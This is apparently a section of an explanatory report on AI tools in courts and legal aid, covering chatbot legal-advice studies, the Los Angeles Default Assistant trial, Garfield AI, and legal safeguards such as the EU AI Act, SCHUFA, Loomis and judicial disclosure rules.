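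The conversations in these reviews were based on court cases about people who had received improper legal help from nonlawyers, in areas where mistakes are especially harmful, so the reviews do not show how chatbots perform on ordinary questions. The attorneys judged the answers by professional standards rather than comparing them with what someone without a lawyer would otherwise have found. Escher and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether people are better off using chatbots than getting no help.

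Their wider audit of 23 models from 2023 to 2026 found that newer models more often give advice about a person's own situation instead of general information. About 81% of all responses suggested a lawyer or another source of legal help. For the typical model, that share fell by about 13 percentage points between the first message and the second. A follow-up question is therefore less likely to prompt this suggestion, even though it may be harder than the first.

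### Deadlines and doubtful answers

Even good legal advice is of little use after a deadline has passed. Stanford Law School notes that a tenant who misses the deadline to answer an eviction lawsuit often loses by default. To work out her deadline, a chatbot needs the name of the court and the date she received the papers. Escher and colleagues point out that a missed deadline in a deportation case may be impossible to undo.

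A person without a lawyer also has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is right. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 first-hand accounts, posted on Reddit, of using AI for legal problems. Only 17.3% reported checking the advice independently, for instance with a legal source, a professional or another chatbot. Separately, 19.6% asked other Reddit users about the advice while they could still act on the replies.

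Some of the others may have checked without saying so, and the reported checks were not always strong, since two chatbots can make the same mistake. On Reddit, 66% of the replies in legal forums discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 11% in forums about AI, which produced most of the replies.

Chatbots can mislead people who have no lawyer. One user nearly failed to deliver court papers to a defendant because a chatbot had invented the court's address. Another, who was facing eviction, reported that ChatGPT had wrongly counted caregiver grants as income. Its most useful advice to that user may have been its repeated reminders to contact a free law firm.

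Far more people reported good results than bad ones. In the four types of dispute that Owens and colleagues report separately, about 53 accounts described a good result and about five a bad one. These counts are weak evidence of how often chatbots help, because people may be more willing to write about a success and nobody verified the results. Good results were more common against an opponent without a lawyer (50%) than against one with a lawyer (26%).

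Some of the successes happened outside court. One landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving a formal letter that cited the law. Court records would not show this benefit because the tenant never filed anything. But a letter that looks as if a lawyer wrote it can also work when it gets the law wrong, so this kind of help may harm someone who was in the right. It may also become less effective as landlords learn that anyone can produce such a letter in a minute.

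### The missing trial

Nobody appears to have published a randomized trial comparing people who use a general chatbot for a real legal problem with people who do not. Without one, it is hard to separate the chatbot's effect from existing differences between users and non-users. In the JUSTICE survey, for example, chatbot users were younger and more likely to have a job.

Researchers could not realistically stop a control group from using ChatGPT, but they could offer an hour of chatbot training to a randomly chosen half of the tenants in an eviction court. The training would cover which dates and documents to mention and how to check a cited law. The trial of JudgeGPT in Pakistan used a similar design and found that training greatly increased use. Researchers could test the tenants' understanding within days and see from court records who had answered the eviction suit on time. To learn whether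 the tenants were better off, researchers would have to ask them months later where they were living and what they owed.

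## What changes when a court or legal aid office runs the tool?

A court holds the case file, so its software can check the papers a landlord or debt collector files even if the defendant never appears. A public chatbot helps only people who ask it and give it the right facts. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County is developing several such court tools with researchers at Stanford. In a simulation, one of them helped law students review debt cases more accurately, but nobody has yet shown that it changes what happens to defendants.

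### The Los Angeles eviction court

Landlords filed about 47,000 eviction cases in Los Angeles County in 2023. Nearly 92% of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants, according to Stanford Report's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*. More than half of the tenants never filed an answer, the defendant's written response to the lawsuit. About a third of cases ended in a default judgment, which a court enters against someone who did not respond or appear.

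The figures come from *A Blueprint for Expanding Access to Justice* (Engstrom, Hagan and colleagues, 2025). Working with the court, the team analyzed about 150,000 filings and interviewed more than 100 court users. Many tenants struggled to understand their notices and deadlines. Stanford Law School's *Justice for All* describes a man who moved out and stopped paying rent after his ceiling collapsed, then missed the deadline to answer because it was buried in fine print. Court clerks regularly see people like him but are not allowed to give them legal advice.

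Landlords' lawyers called the report unfair and said it ignored the burdens on property owners, according to Daily Journal's *Landlords push back on Stanford study criticizing eviction practices* (2025). They have a point insofar as a default does not prove that the tenant had a defense, since some tenants owe the rent and have none. But when a tenant does not answer, only the court is left to check whether the landlord followed the law.

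### How the Default Assistant works

The Default Assistant helps court staff find legal errors before the court enters a default judgment. The version with published results covers debt collection, not evictions. It reviews lawsuits by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from the original lender. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt collection cases respond. Staff review up to 30,000 default requests a year and spend about four minutes on each.

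*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4%, a major defect, such as a lawsuit filed too late, should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the debt buyer should have corrected before judgment. If the 4% rate held for 30,000 requests a year, the court would wrongly enter about 1,200 judgments.

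California gives a debt buyer four years from the last payment to sue. The software checks this and six other requirements in the following way:

1. It converts the case file, about 55 pages on average, into searchable text.
2. For each point it has to check, it retrieves the four or ten most relevant pages.
3. An LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, picks out quotes and tables from those pages, such as a sentence giving the date of the last payment.
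4. Ordinary software looks for each quote in the original file and discards any it cannot find.
5. The LLM uses the remaining evidence to mark the point "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and explains why.
6. A staff member can open the page with the quote highlighted, and then decides.

The fourth step guards against invented quotes, but it does not help if the software retrieves the wrong pages or the LLM misreads a real quote.

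Worledge and colleagues suggest that a similar tool could help with evictions, where staff have to examine leases and rent ledgers. In the eviction example, it could compare the notice of March 3 with the lawsuit of March 14 and flag the three missing days, even if the tenant had filed nothing. But it would miss the broken heating and her $500 cash payment unless the landlord's papers mentioned them.

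### Did reviewers catch more errors?

To test the tool, Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases to review, with up to ten minutes per case. All the students had the case files and a checklist, but only a randomly chosen group saw the tool's recommendations. That group judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the students without the tool. The group with the tool was also about 26% faster, which saved roughly 90 seconds per case.

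The paper analyzes 204 reviews from each group, or 408 in total. Sixty-six students with 12 cases each would have produced 792 reviews, and the paper does not account for the other 384.

The gains varied with the type of defect:

| What the defect should lead to | Defects caught without the tool | Defects caught with the tool | Valid papers accepted without the tool | Valid papers accepted with the tool |
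|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the judgment | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 82% | 91% |
| Reducing the amount | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 93% | 91% |
| Correcting the papers | 38 of 44 | 39 of 44 | 69% | 82% |

The tool helped defendants most by catching claims for excessive amounts. It caught only one more of the defects that should have prevented a judgment altogether. Much of the improvement in accuracy came from students no longer rejecting valid papers, which helps debt buyers.

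The balance could be different in the real court, where staff rarely reject requests. In a sample of 92, the court rejected none for the reasons studied, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. The tool would therefore have few wrong rejections to prevent and more missed defects to find.

The tool may not save the court much time, but it might give the court a better check in the same time. Students using the tool took a little over four minutes per case, about as long as court staff take now. A printed checklist, which the court's standard procedure does not include, could provide some of this benefit at almost no cost.

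The software alone was right about 93% of the time, so the students who used it added at most one percentage point. They caught most of its mistakes but followed some they might have avoided without it. Since their accuracy was barely higher than the software's, they must also have overruled it in some cases where it was right.

The researchers plan a year-long study in the court, which could show whether staff keep opening the cited pages once the tool becomes routine. In *Can AI reduce the work it creates?*, Schwartz (2026) supports court-run tools of this kind but shares Crootof's concern about software that repeats its mistakes.

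### Referrals, online settlement and a clearer notice

The referral tool will ask people about their legal problem and list suitable places to get help, with instructions for contacting them. People will be able to use it through the court's website, forms, public kiosks or staff. This could save a tenant hours of searching, but it cannot add lawyers to legal aid offices, which already turn away many eligible applicants. The number of people who get help would therefore be a better measure of success than the number of referrals.

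The third AI project is a platform for online dispute resolution, in which the parties try to settle their case through a website. The Stanford team is designing it with ODR.com and the American Arbitration Association, which also runs the AI Arbitrator described earlier. According to Stanford Law School, many previous platforms simply moved the court's procedural barriers online. A tenant who could have won because of the short notice might also agree to move out before she learns of that defense, and a high settlement rate would not show that this had happened.

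The team's randomized trial of redesigned eviction notices is a separate project that does not depend on AI. Its registration, *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026), describes a plan to divide 20,000 cases into ten groups by the last digit of the case number. Each group would receive one of five versions of the notice, with or without text-message reminders. Some versions link to the tenant's case documents or to an online tool for filing an answer.

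| Project | Main users | Uses AI | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default Assistant | Court staff | Yes | Simulation with law students |
| Referral tool | People without lawyers, court staff | Yes | None |
| Online dispute resolution | Both parties | Planned | None |
| Redesigned notices | Tenants | No | None |

The registered period for sending the notices ran from April to September 2026, and the trial ends in December 2027. About 40% of tenants file an answer under the current notice. The trial is large enough to detect a rise in that share of about three percentage points from the redesign, or two from the text messages. The researchers hope to use credit records and phone location data to learn how tenants fare afterward.

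For tenants who currently do nothing, a clearer notice could help more than a chatbot, because the court sends a notice to everyone, while the referral tool and the settlement platform help only the tenants who use them.

### AI in legal aid offices

Legal aid lawyers can use commercial AI products without waiting for a court to build its own. For *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 people access for up to two months to paid tools, including GPT-4, the legal assistant CoCounsel and the document automation tool Gavel. Participants mostly used them for lower-risk work, such as writing summaries and first drafts and putting legal language into plain English.

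By the end of the study, 90% of participants said they were more productive and 75% planned to continue using the tools. But only a quarter reported a medium or high increase in productivity, according to Law360. Every participant received the tools, so there was no comparison group without AI. The results are also self-reported and do not show whether the offices helped more clients.

Chien and Kim randomized who received extra support (examples from colleagues, office hours and individual assistance). Of those who received it, 88% reported a positive effect from using AI, compared with 62% of the others. People who have had personal help may give more favorable answers. Still, the finding is consistent with the Pakistani trial, in which training greatly increased judges' use of JudgeGPT. A legal aid office that buys licenses should probably budget for training too.

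This early result came from an older generation of models, and adoption has since grown. A 2025 survey found that 74% of legal aid organizations used AI, twice the rate for the wider legal profession, according to LawSites' *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025). The survey had only 112 respondents, according to *88% of Legal Aid Professionals See AI as Key*, and was conducted by Everlaw, which published that article and sells legal software.

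More recent projects show that reliable tools take a lot of work to build. *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes five prototypes that Stanford students built with three legal aid organizations. None of the prototypes was ready for wide release by the summer of 2026.

One prototype, built by students, looks for defects in eviction notices. Their first version matched fixed patterns, and its accuracy stalled at around 20%. They got more promising results by giving an LLM a written test for each defect and requiring it to quote the words in the notice that it relied on.

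Another prototype interviews tenants with disabilities and drafts letters asking their landlords for changes. In a long conversation, it could lose track of an early request, such as permission to keep a support animal, and write a polished letter without it. To prevent this, the students had the tool save each important fact as the tenant gave it and write the letter from that record. A tenant using a general chatbot at home would have no such team checking for omissions.

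Alaska's court system expected its chatbot project to take three months, but testing and refinement took more than a year, *When courts meet GenAI* (Butler, 2026) reports. Other courts cannot easily copy a finished tool because the roughly 14,000 local court jurisdictions in the United States lack standardized technology, according to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts*.

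### What public defenders want from AI

Public defenders represent people accused of crimes who cannot afford a lawyer. Some handle so many cases that they can spend only a few hours on each client. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* reports interviews with 17 people who work or have worked in public defense. Most had not used AI professionally, but 16 were eager to use it to review evidence.

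Prosecutors may hand over 12 hours of video, 10 of them irrelevant to the crime. Software could transcribe the recordings, remove duplicates or find the moment when an officer read the defendant his rights. One lawyer said such a tool had saved two hours by showing where to fast-forward. The interviewees would still check the original recording, which is much quicker when they know where to look. Legal research, the main purpose of many AI products for lawyers, was a fairly small part of the interviewees' work.

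Confidentiality often rules out the most useful applications. Prosecutors sometimes share unredacted bank records or the names of informants only if the defense agrees not to submit them to an AI system. Such an agreement can prohibit even automatic transcription. Many interviewees wanted software that would keep all data in their office, but that costs money. One private lawyer who takes public defense cases could not even afford a standard legal database.

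The interviewees saw little use for AI during a hearing, since a lawyer cannot stop mid-argument to check a suggestion. Some courtrooms also ban electronic devices. AI might help a lawyer prepare questions beforehand, but clients may not tell a machine painful facts that can affect their sentence. For example, a judge might impose a shorter sentence after learning that a defendant grew up with domestic violence.

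### Garfield AI

Garfield is a law firm in England whose service is an AI assistant for recovering unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees solicitors in England and Wales, authorized it in May 2025 as the first firm of its kind.

A user uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract. The software checks whether the claim is still within the time limit and whether the debtor appears solvent. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, it then drafts either a reminder, which costs £2, or a formal letter threatening a lawsuit, which costs £7.50. If the debtor replies, it drafts a response. It can also file the claim, request a default judgment and prepare the documents for trial. Once a claim is filed, Garfield takes the fixed legal costs that court rules allow.

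The user supplies the facts and approves every step. The SRA does not allow the software to propose case law, because of the risk of hallucinations. Named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces, and the firm must carry insurance. Users of a general chatbot have neither protection. At launch, the founder, Philip Young, checked all the output himself, according to the Law Gazette. He acknowledged that this would not be possible if the service took off, and planned to move to checking samples.

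Garfield's first win at trial came in May 2026. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant, was owed £7,000 by a client who had a solicitor and a barrister. The software wrote her claim, her response to a counterclaim and four witness statements, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. A human barrister then argued her case in a three-hour hearing. LawFuel's *AI Law Firm Scores UK Courtroom First* puts the cost of recovering the money at about £400.

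Young says there would have been no case without Garfield, because she could not afford lawyers. This is plausible, and the benefit may be greatest for claims too small to interest a solicitor. The firm reports that users have started more than 600 claims, worth about £30 to £10,000 each, and that it has "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000. Most cases settled before a ruling, according to PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court*. These totals do not show how many users got their money, or how many of the people they pursued had a good reason not to pay.

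### Cheaper claims for landlords and debt collectors

The savings that helped Taquidir are also available to large companies. Garfield's early users ranged from sole traders to big corporations, and Young told Legal Futures that law firms had immediately seen how to pursue more small debts without hiring more staff.

Suppose a company owns 1,000 debts of $500 each and expects to collect an average of $200 from each lawsuit. If a lawsuit costs $250, the company loses money by suing. If software reduces the cost to $100, the company can sue all 1,000 people and expect to make $100,000. It needs to set up the process only once, while each defendant has to learn how to respond to a lawsuit. When 94% of defendants do not respond, as in Los Angeles, the company seldom has to argue its case.

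Landlords with many apartments have the same advantage over individual tenants. They could use software to fill in hundreds of eviction claims from their rent records. Corporate landlords' filings in Los Angeles were already rising between 2019 and 2023, while fewer tenants filed answers.

Better software for plaintiffs could also help some defendants. Young argues that defendants benefit when claims are properly presented, and Schwartz proposes tools that would let lawyers catch defects before they file. But correct paperwork does not prove that the defendant owes the money. If a tenant has paid $500 in cash and does not answer the lawsuit, a tidy rent ledger that omits the payment will pass the court's check more easily than a messy one.

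It is uncertain whether AI has already increased debt lawsuits. Worledge and colleagues expect that debt buyers may use it to file more, but collection cases in Los Angeles have been rising since early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The rise in people suing without a lawyer, described in the previous section, does not show what large companies are doing.

Courts can influence who benefits through how they use the time the tool saves. If the Los Angeles court used the time the Default Assistant saves to examine the evidence more closely, defendants would gain. Several of its judges are already considering stricter rules on evidence, although these would require more manual review. If the court instead used the time to approve more requests, debt buyers would get their judgments sooner.

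### Software for the poor, lawyers for the rich?

Critics of legal AI for poor people fear a two-tier system, in which people with money have lawyers and everyone else has software. One public defender said, "Clients have a right to counsel, not to machines." Law360's *AI Legal Tools Could Be Too Pricey For Those Most In Need* reports that the costs of the software and an internet connection can compete with food and housing. A free tool from a court would remove the cost of the software but not the cost of the connection.

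The reply is that a two-tier system already exists. *Responsible Use Of AI Could Bridge The Justice Gap* (Hagan and Groff, 2024) points out that most people facing a problem such as an eviction or a debt lawsuit cannot get affordable help. In Los Angeles, 86% of tenants had no lawyer in 2023. For most of them, a tool could be worth having even if it were much worse than a lawyer.

This reply is convincing when legal aid has turned a tenant away, provided that the tool does not mislead her. It does not justify replacing the lawyers that other tenants have now. It is also much weaker in criminal cases, because the Constitution already entitles defendants to a lawyer, and a government that offered them a chatbot instead would be taking that lawyer away.

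The objection also grows stronger over time. A legislature could cite a cheap chatbot as a reason to cut legal aid. Tenants who lost their lawyers would then be worse off, even if the chatbot helped people who previously had nothing.

Giving software to legal aid lawyers largely avoids the problem, because their clients still have a lawyer. But Chien and Kim think this would only slightly increase the number of people served. They see more potential in tools that legal aid lawyers design for the public to use directly. A legal aid office could let such a tool handle routine letters and pass a tenant to a lawyer when she has a court date or a disputed defense. The office would need enough lawyers to take those cases.

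## Which safeguards keep the decision human and open to challenge?

Courts in many countries require a person to make the decision, but they disagree about whether judges must tell the parties when they use AI. A losing party who never sees a tool's output can contest only the judge's written reasons, which may not mention the tool. Checking sources has the strongest evidence of the common safeguards, but it works only for statements a reader can look up.

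### What the English judiciary allows

The English judiciary published a statement on AI on October 9, 2026. According to Scottish Legal News, the statement bars AI from deciding the outcome of a case or replacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges must review, verify and approve any AI material they use, and they remain fully accountable for it.

Judges may use only approved tools. According to *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026), these must store data in the UK, protect it to a business standard and have no access to the web. Blocking web access helps protect confidential papers, but the tool then cannot look up recent judgments, so it suits summarizing a file better than researching the law. A steering group led by Sir Colin Birss assesses the legal, ethical and security issues before a new product can go ahead.

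The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary wrote the statement mainly for the senior judges and officials overseeing AI adoption. Individual judges follow the Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which requires them to read the underlying documents themselves. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, or to find law they cannot verify independently. The Ministry of Justice nevertheless plans to test AI for case analysis and legal research in the Crown Court, Scottish Legal News reported. The guidance criticizes legal analysis by public chatbots in particular, so the plan may not contradict it, but judges will need to know which advice applies to the new assistants.

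"Displace" will be the hardest word in the statement to apply. Suppose the judge in the eviction example receives a draft possession order with reasons, reads the file, agrees and signs. If she would have spotted that the notice was three days short, the draft only saved her some typing. Otherwise, the software did the reasoning. Her signature doesn't show which of these happened.

Guidelines from Quebec's courts similarly allow generative AI for some supporting tasks but not for reasoning, assessing evidence or deliberation. Saint-Arnaud (2026) described them in September in *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*. According to CFJC Today, the guidelines followed a newspaper report in March that a Quebec decision cited cases that did not exist.

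### How the EU AI Act treats court tools

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties according to risk. It treats a tool as high-risk if its purpose is to help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) attributes this classification to the danger of bias, error and opacity, and considers software that makes predictions for criminal courts a clear example of a high-risk tool.

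Sellers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, document how the system works and ensure that it keeps logs. They must also design it so that people can oversee it and stay alert to automation bias. A court that uses such a system must assign the oversight to people with suitable training. If a decision based on the system's output harms someone's rights, that person can ask for an explanation of what role the system played. These rules would give the tenant more protection than the English guidance does.

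The Act exempts tools that do not materially influence a decision. An exempt tool may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment that someone else makes. The exemption never covers profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict whether a defendant will come to court. An explanatory note in the Act gives anonymizing judgments as an example of work that is not high-risk.

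Birss's practice of asking software to find inconsistencies in a finished judgment would fit the exemption, while software that profiles defendants to score their risk would not. A one-page summary of sixty text messages is harder to classify because it looks like preparation but can decide the case if it omits the message about the broken heating. The seller makes the first assessment of whether the exemption applies, and calling the summary preparatory saves the seller a great deal of work.

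*Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports concern that social workers' use of these tools is affecting the integrity of written documents. A family court may rely on those documents when it decides where a child will live.

The Act also covers only software that meets its definition of AI. Gültekin-Várkonyi notes that some rule-based tools may fall outside the definition and still substantially affect litigants. The Public Safety Assessment might be one of them, because a clerk can add up its points by hand, and Robodebt's averaging formula probably would have been another.

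The high-risk duties for court tools were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For now, parties have to rely mainly on national law and data protection law.

### When is a score itself the decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that provide suitable safeguards. The word "solely" may let an organization avoid this rule by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends.

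In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to someone else. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another organization "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low.

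The court wanted to close a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency could say it had made no decision. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough.

By the same logic, a judge who nearly always follows a tool may have left the decision to whoever built it. This extends SCHUFA beyond its facts, which concerned contracts. Criminal courts come under a separate EU directive with a similar rule on automated decisions. Unlike the bank, a judge must hear both sides and give reasons that an appeal court can examine. This important difference shrinks if the software also writes the reasons.

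The share of recommendations a judge follows does not show how strongly she relies on them. Suppose two judges each follow 98 recommendations out of 100. Judge A hears difficult cases and would have agreed with the tool in only 80 of them without seeing its recommendations, so the tool has removed 18 of her 20 disagreements, or 90%. Judge B hears simple cases and would have agreed in 97 anyway, so the tool has removed one of her three disagreements. Judge A's reliance is much closer to that of the bank in SCHUFA.

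The Dane County trial allows the same calculation for real judges. Their decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the tool and 24.5% with it. The tool removed about a fifth of the disagreements, so these judges relied on it far less heavily than the banks did. A defendant could not measure this reliance from his own file, because the calculation requires a comparison group and records of many cases.

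British law now addresses the problem more directly. Legislation passed in 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with rules that depend on whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in a decision. Someone who approves every recommendation in ten seconds would probably fail that test, but it will be hard to say how much more involvement is needed.

### The secret formula in Loomis

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge referred to a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the report's accuracy because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret.

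In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the risk score's inputs, which came from public records and his own answers. The court also ruled that a judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Each report must warn that the formula is secret, that studies have questioned its treatment of minority offenders and that nobody had validated it for Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the ruling in place.

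Checking the inputs protects a defendant because it would reveal an error such as a missed court date that belonged to another man, but it does not show how much each fact counted toward the score. Similarly, a judge can learn from the warnings to be careful, but not whether the score is too high or too low. Courts could still have risk scores if the law did not allow secrecy, because the developers of the Public Safety Assessment publish the points it assigns to each factor.

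The Wisconsin Supreme Court also accepted the trial judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. That would mean the report was unnecessary, and Loomis had no way to prove the judge mistaken. A court that asks judges whether a tool influenced them will rarely get better evidence than their own word.

### Pakistan's warning to judges

In a Pakistani Supreme Court judgment reported in April 2025, Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah wrote that delegating "core adjudicative functions" to AI would be misconduct, according to 24 News HD's *Artificial intelligence can't substitute judge's decision-making*. But he endorsed using AI for research, drafting, summarizing records and identifying the key legal questions, and recommended that two official bodies write guidelines.

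The threat of discipline is stronger than anything in the English guidance, but the boundary is unclear because identifying the key legal question is already a large part of judging. When a judge asked JudgeGPT whether an accused smuggler was entitled to bail, the software's log would not show whether she was testing her own view or had not formed one.

### The stalled American rule

US federal rulemakers have concentrated on AI evidence that parties bring to court, not on tools that judges use themselves. As an example of the gap they want to fill, Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty (Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

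A proposed Rule 707 would have applied the reliability standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), some public commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

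In May 2026 the committee revised the rule but decided not to move it forward. The new draft would ordinarily require notice to the other side and an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases, other proof, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate, could replace the expert. The committee would also have judges consider whether the opponent has access to the system and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

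The committee's parent body sent the proposal back for more study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether it needs the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The proposal remained stalled in November 2026, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario is going ahead, with draft rules on AI evidence and deepfakes due in November, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

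Rule 707 would not have helped Loomis, because the federal rules of evidence do not bind state courts. Even in federal court, they mostly do not apply to bail and sentencing hearings, where judges see risk scores. But the committee's questions about access and auditing are worth asking about any tool a judge uses.

### Limits on tasks, testing and training

Limiting the tasks given to software is meant to keep it away from work that the judge could not check or should not delegate. The judge then loses whatever time the software would have saved on that work. Written limits are also easy to break. The intern in Judge Neals's office used ChatGPT despite a ban, and judges in the Pakistani trial kept asking open-ended legal questions that their course had discouraged.

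Limits built into software apply even when users forget them. Garfield, the English debt recovery firm, is not allowed to let its software propose case law, so users cannot get an invented case from it. A court could similarly give judges a tool that edits finished text but does not answer legal questions, though judges could still use a public chatbot at home.

Testing a tool before use can reveal that it is unreliable or unsuitable for a particular court. The UK Home Office's pilot found that 9% of AI interview summaries were too flawed to keep. Local tests showed that the Public Safety Assessment sorted defendants well in Bernalillo County but poorly in Dane County.

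Testing a tool well takes time, as Alaska's courts found with their chatbot, and the results go out of date. A tool that passed may perform differently after the seller updates the model or the court changes its procedures, as New Mexico did when it added hearings that defendants could miss.

What a court tests also matters. In a pilot in the Philippines, AI cut transcription time by an average of 50%, according to Inquirer.net's *SC: AI must only help, 'not replace,' human judgment* (2026), but that figure does not measure how many words the software got wrong. Sackman (2025) told Parliament in *Courts* that English judges' version of Copilot went through a data protection impact assessment. Such an assessment concerns personal data, and a tool can handle that data safely but still summarize it badly.

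Training addresses misuse by people who do not understand a tool. The AI Act, as adopted, made training a general duty for organizations that sell or use AI. The Pakistani trial is the best evidence that training moves judges toward safer uses. But the trial did not test whether trained judges catch more of the tool's mistakes, so courts should not treat an attendance certificate as proof that they do.

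### Checking sources

New York's courts prohibit AI legal research and analysis without independent verification, according to CADE Project's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use*. Verification is meant to catch invented cases, false quotations and misstated facts. In the Los Angeles simulation, law students whose tool linked each finding to a page in the file reviewed cases more accurately than students without the tool. The simulation tested the recommendations and links together, so the links may explain only part of the difference.

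Checking the sources in a memo with 15 citations takes about an hour. A court can reduce that time by buying software that highlights the quoted words in the original. But source checking won't show a judge that a summary left out the January text message, or that a 30% risk should have been 24%. The English rule that judges must read the underlying documents deals with omissions, but following it takes up much of the time that a summary was supposed to save.

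Ben Green's criticism of human oversight applies to rules that require judges to verify every AI output, because such a rule works only as well as the judges' time and ability allow. A court that took verification seriously would set aside hours for it, and might also plant a few errors in practice files to see how many its reviewers catch.

### Should judges disclose that they used AI?

The Supreme Court of the Philippines requires anyone in the judiciary who uses an AI tool in a court process to disclose that use and explain it in plain language. The disclosure must include the reason for using the tool, its version, and the level of AI involvement and human oversight, Inquirer.net reported. English judges, by contrast, have no general duty to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment.

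The argument for disclosure is that people cannot contest an influence they do not know about. The Sedona Conference, an American legal research group, urges particular caution in its guidelines when parties may have no chance to challenge AI-generated information that affects the result, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Judges and AI*. If the tenant knew that software had summarized her messages, she could ask whether the judge had also read the originals. Secret use of AI also damages trust if an invented case later reveals it.

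Defenders of the English approach can reply that judges have never had to reveal which clerk wrote a memo or which textbook they opened. The judge answers for the final text, and a party can appeal against its errors whoever made them. AI is also built into ordinary search engines and word processors, so a strict duty to disclose its use could put an uninformative standard notice on every judgment. Losing parties might challenge sound decisions merely because the judge disclosed using AI, and judges might avoid useful tools as a result.

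The evidence does not settle which safeguards keep the decision human and open to challenge. A study that Crootof cites found that people saw automated decisions as less legitimate, but not when they were notified of the automation. This weakens the fear that disclosure will harm trust. But the study measured attitudes, and a notice could improve them without helping anyone find a mistake.

In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England, recommended a compromise for the parties' own documents. Lawyers who take responsibility for a document would not have to declare AI use. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, and experts would make a similar declaration (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*, 2026). The difference makes sense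 because an opponent can look up the law a lawyer relies on, but not what a witness remembers.

The same distinction could work for judges. A precedent suggested by AI appears in the judge's reasons, where anyone can read it, but the reasons may not reveal how an AI summary of the evidence or an AI score of a defendant affected the result. Judges should therefore disclose AI summaries and scores, even if they don't disclose that AI suggested a precedent. A useful notice would name the task, such as "software summarized the text messages", because "AI assisted with this judgment" is too vague for a party to investigate.

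Disclosure inside the judge's office is less controversial. The Supreme Court of Victoria's guidelines (2026) advise judges to tell their staff how they may use AI and how much of that use they must disclose to the judge. Disclosure takes almost no effort, and colleagues then know when to look for invented quotations.

### Access to the output and the right to appeal

A notice is of limited use without the output itself. A risk score is easy to disclose, and seeing it can be decisive. A defendant who receives the score, the points that make it up and the facts behind them can spot a missed court date wrongly attributed to him and say so at the hearing, which he could not do if he knew only that he scored 4.

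Access to drafts is more difficult, because courts traditionally keep a judge's deliberations confidential. Publishing every draft would discourage judges from trying out arguments they might later reject. But a summary of the evidence is closer to a document in the case than to a private thought. The American Arbitration Association already lets parties correct its software's summaries, although it withholds the draft award. A court could do the same, though this would add a few days and some arguments over wording. A software seller may also object that access exposes trade secrets, as the maker of COMPAS did.

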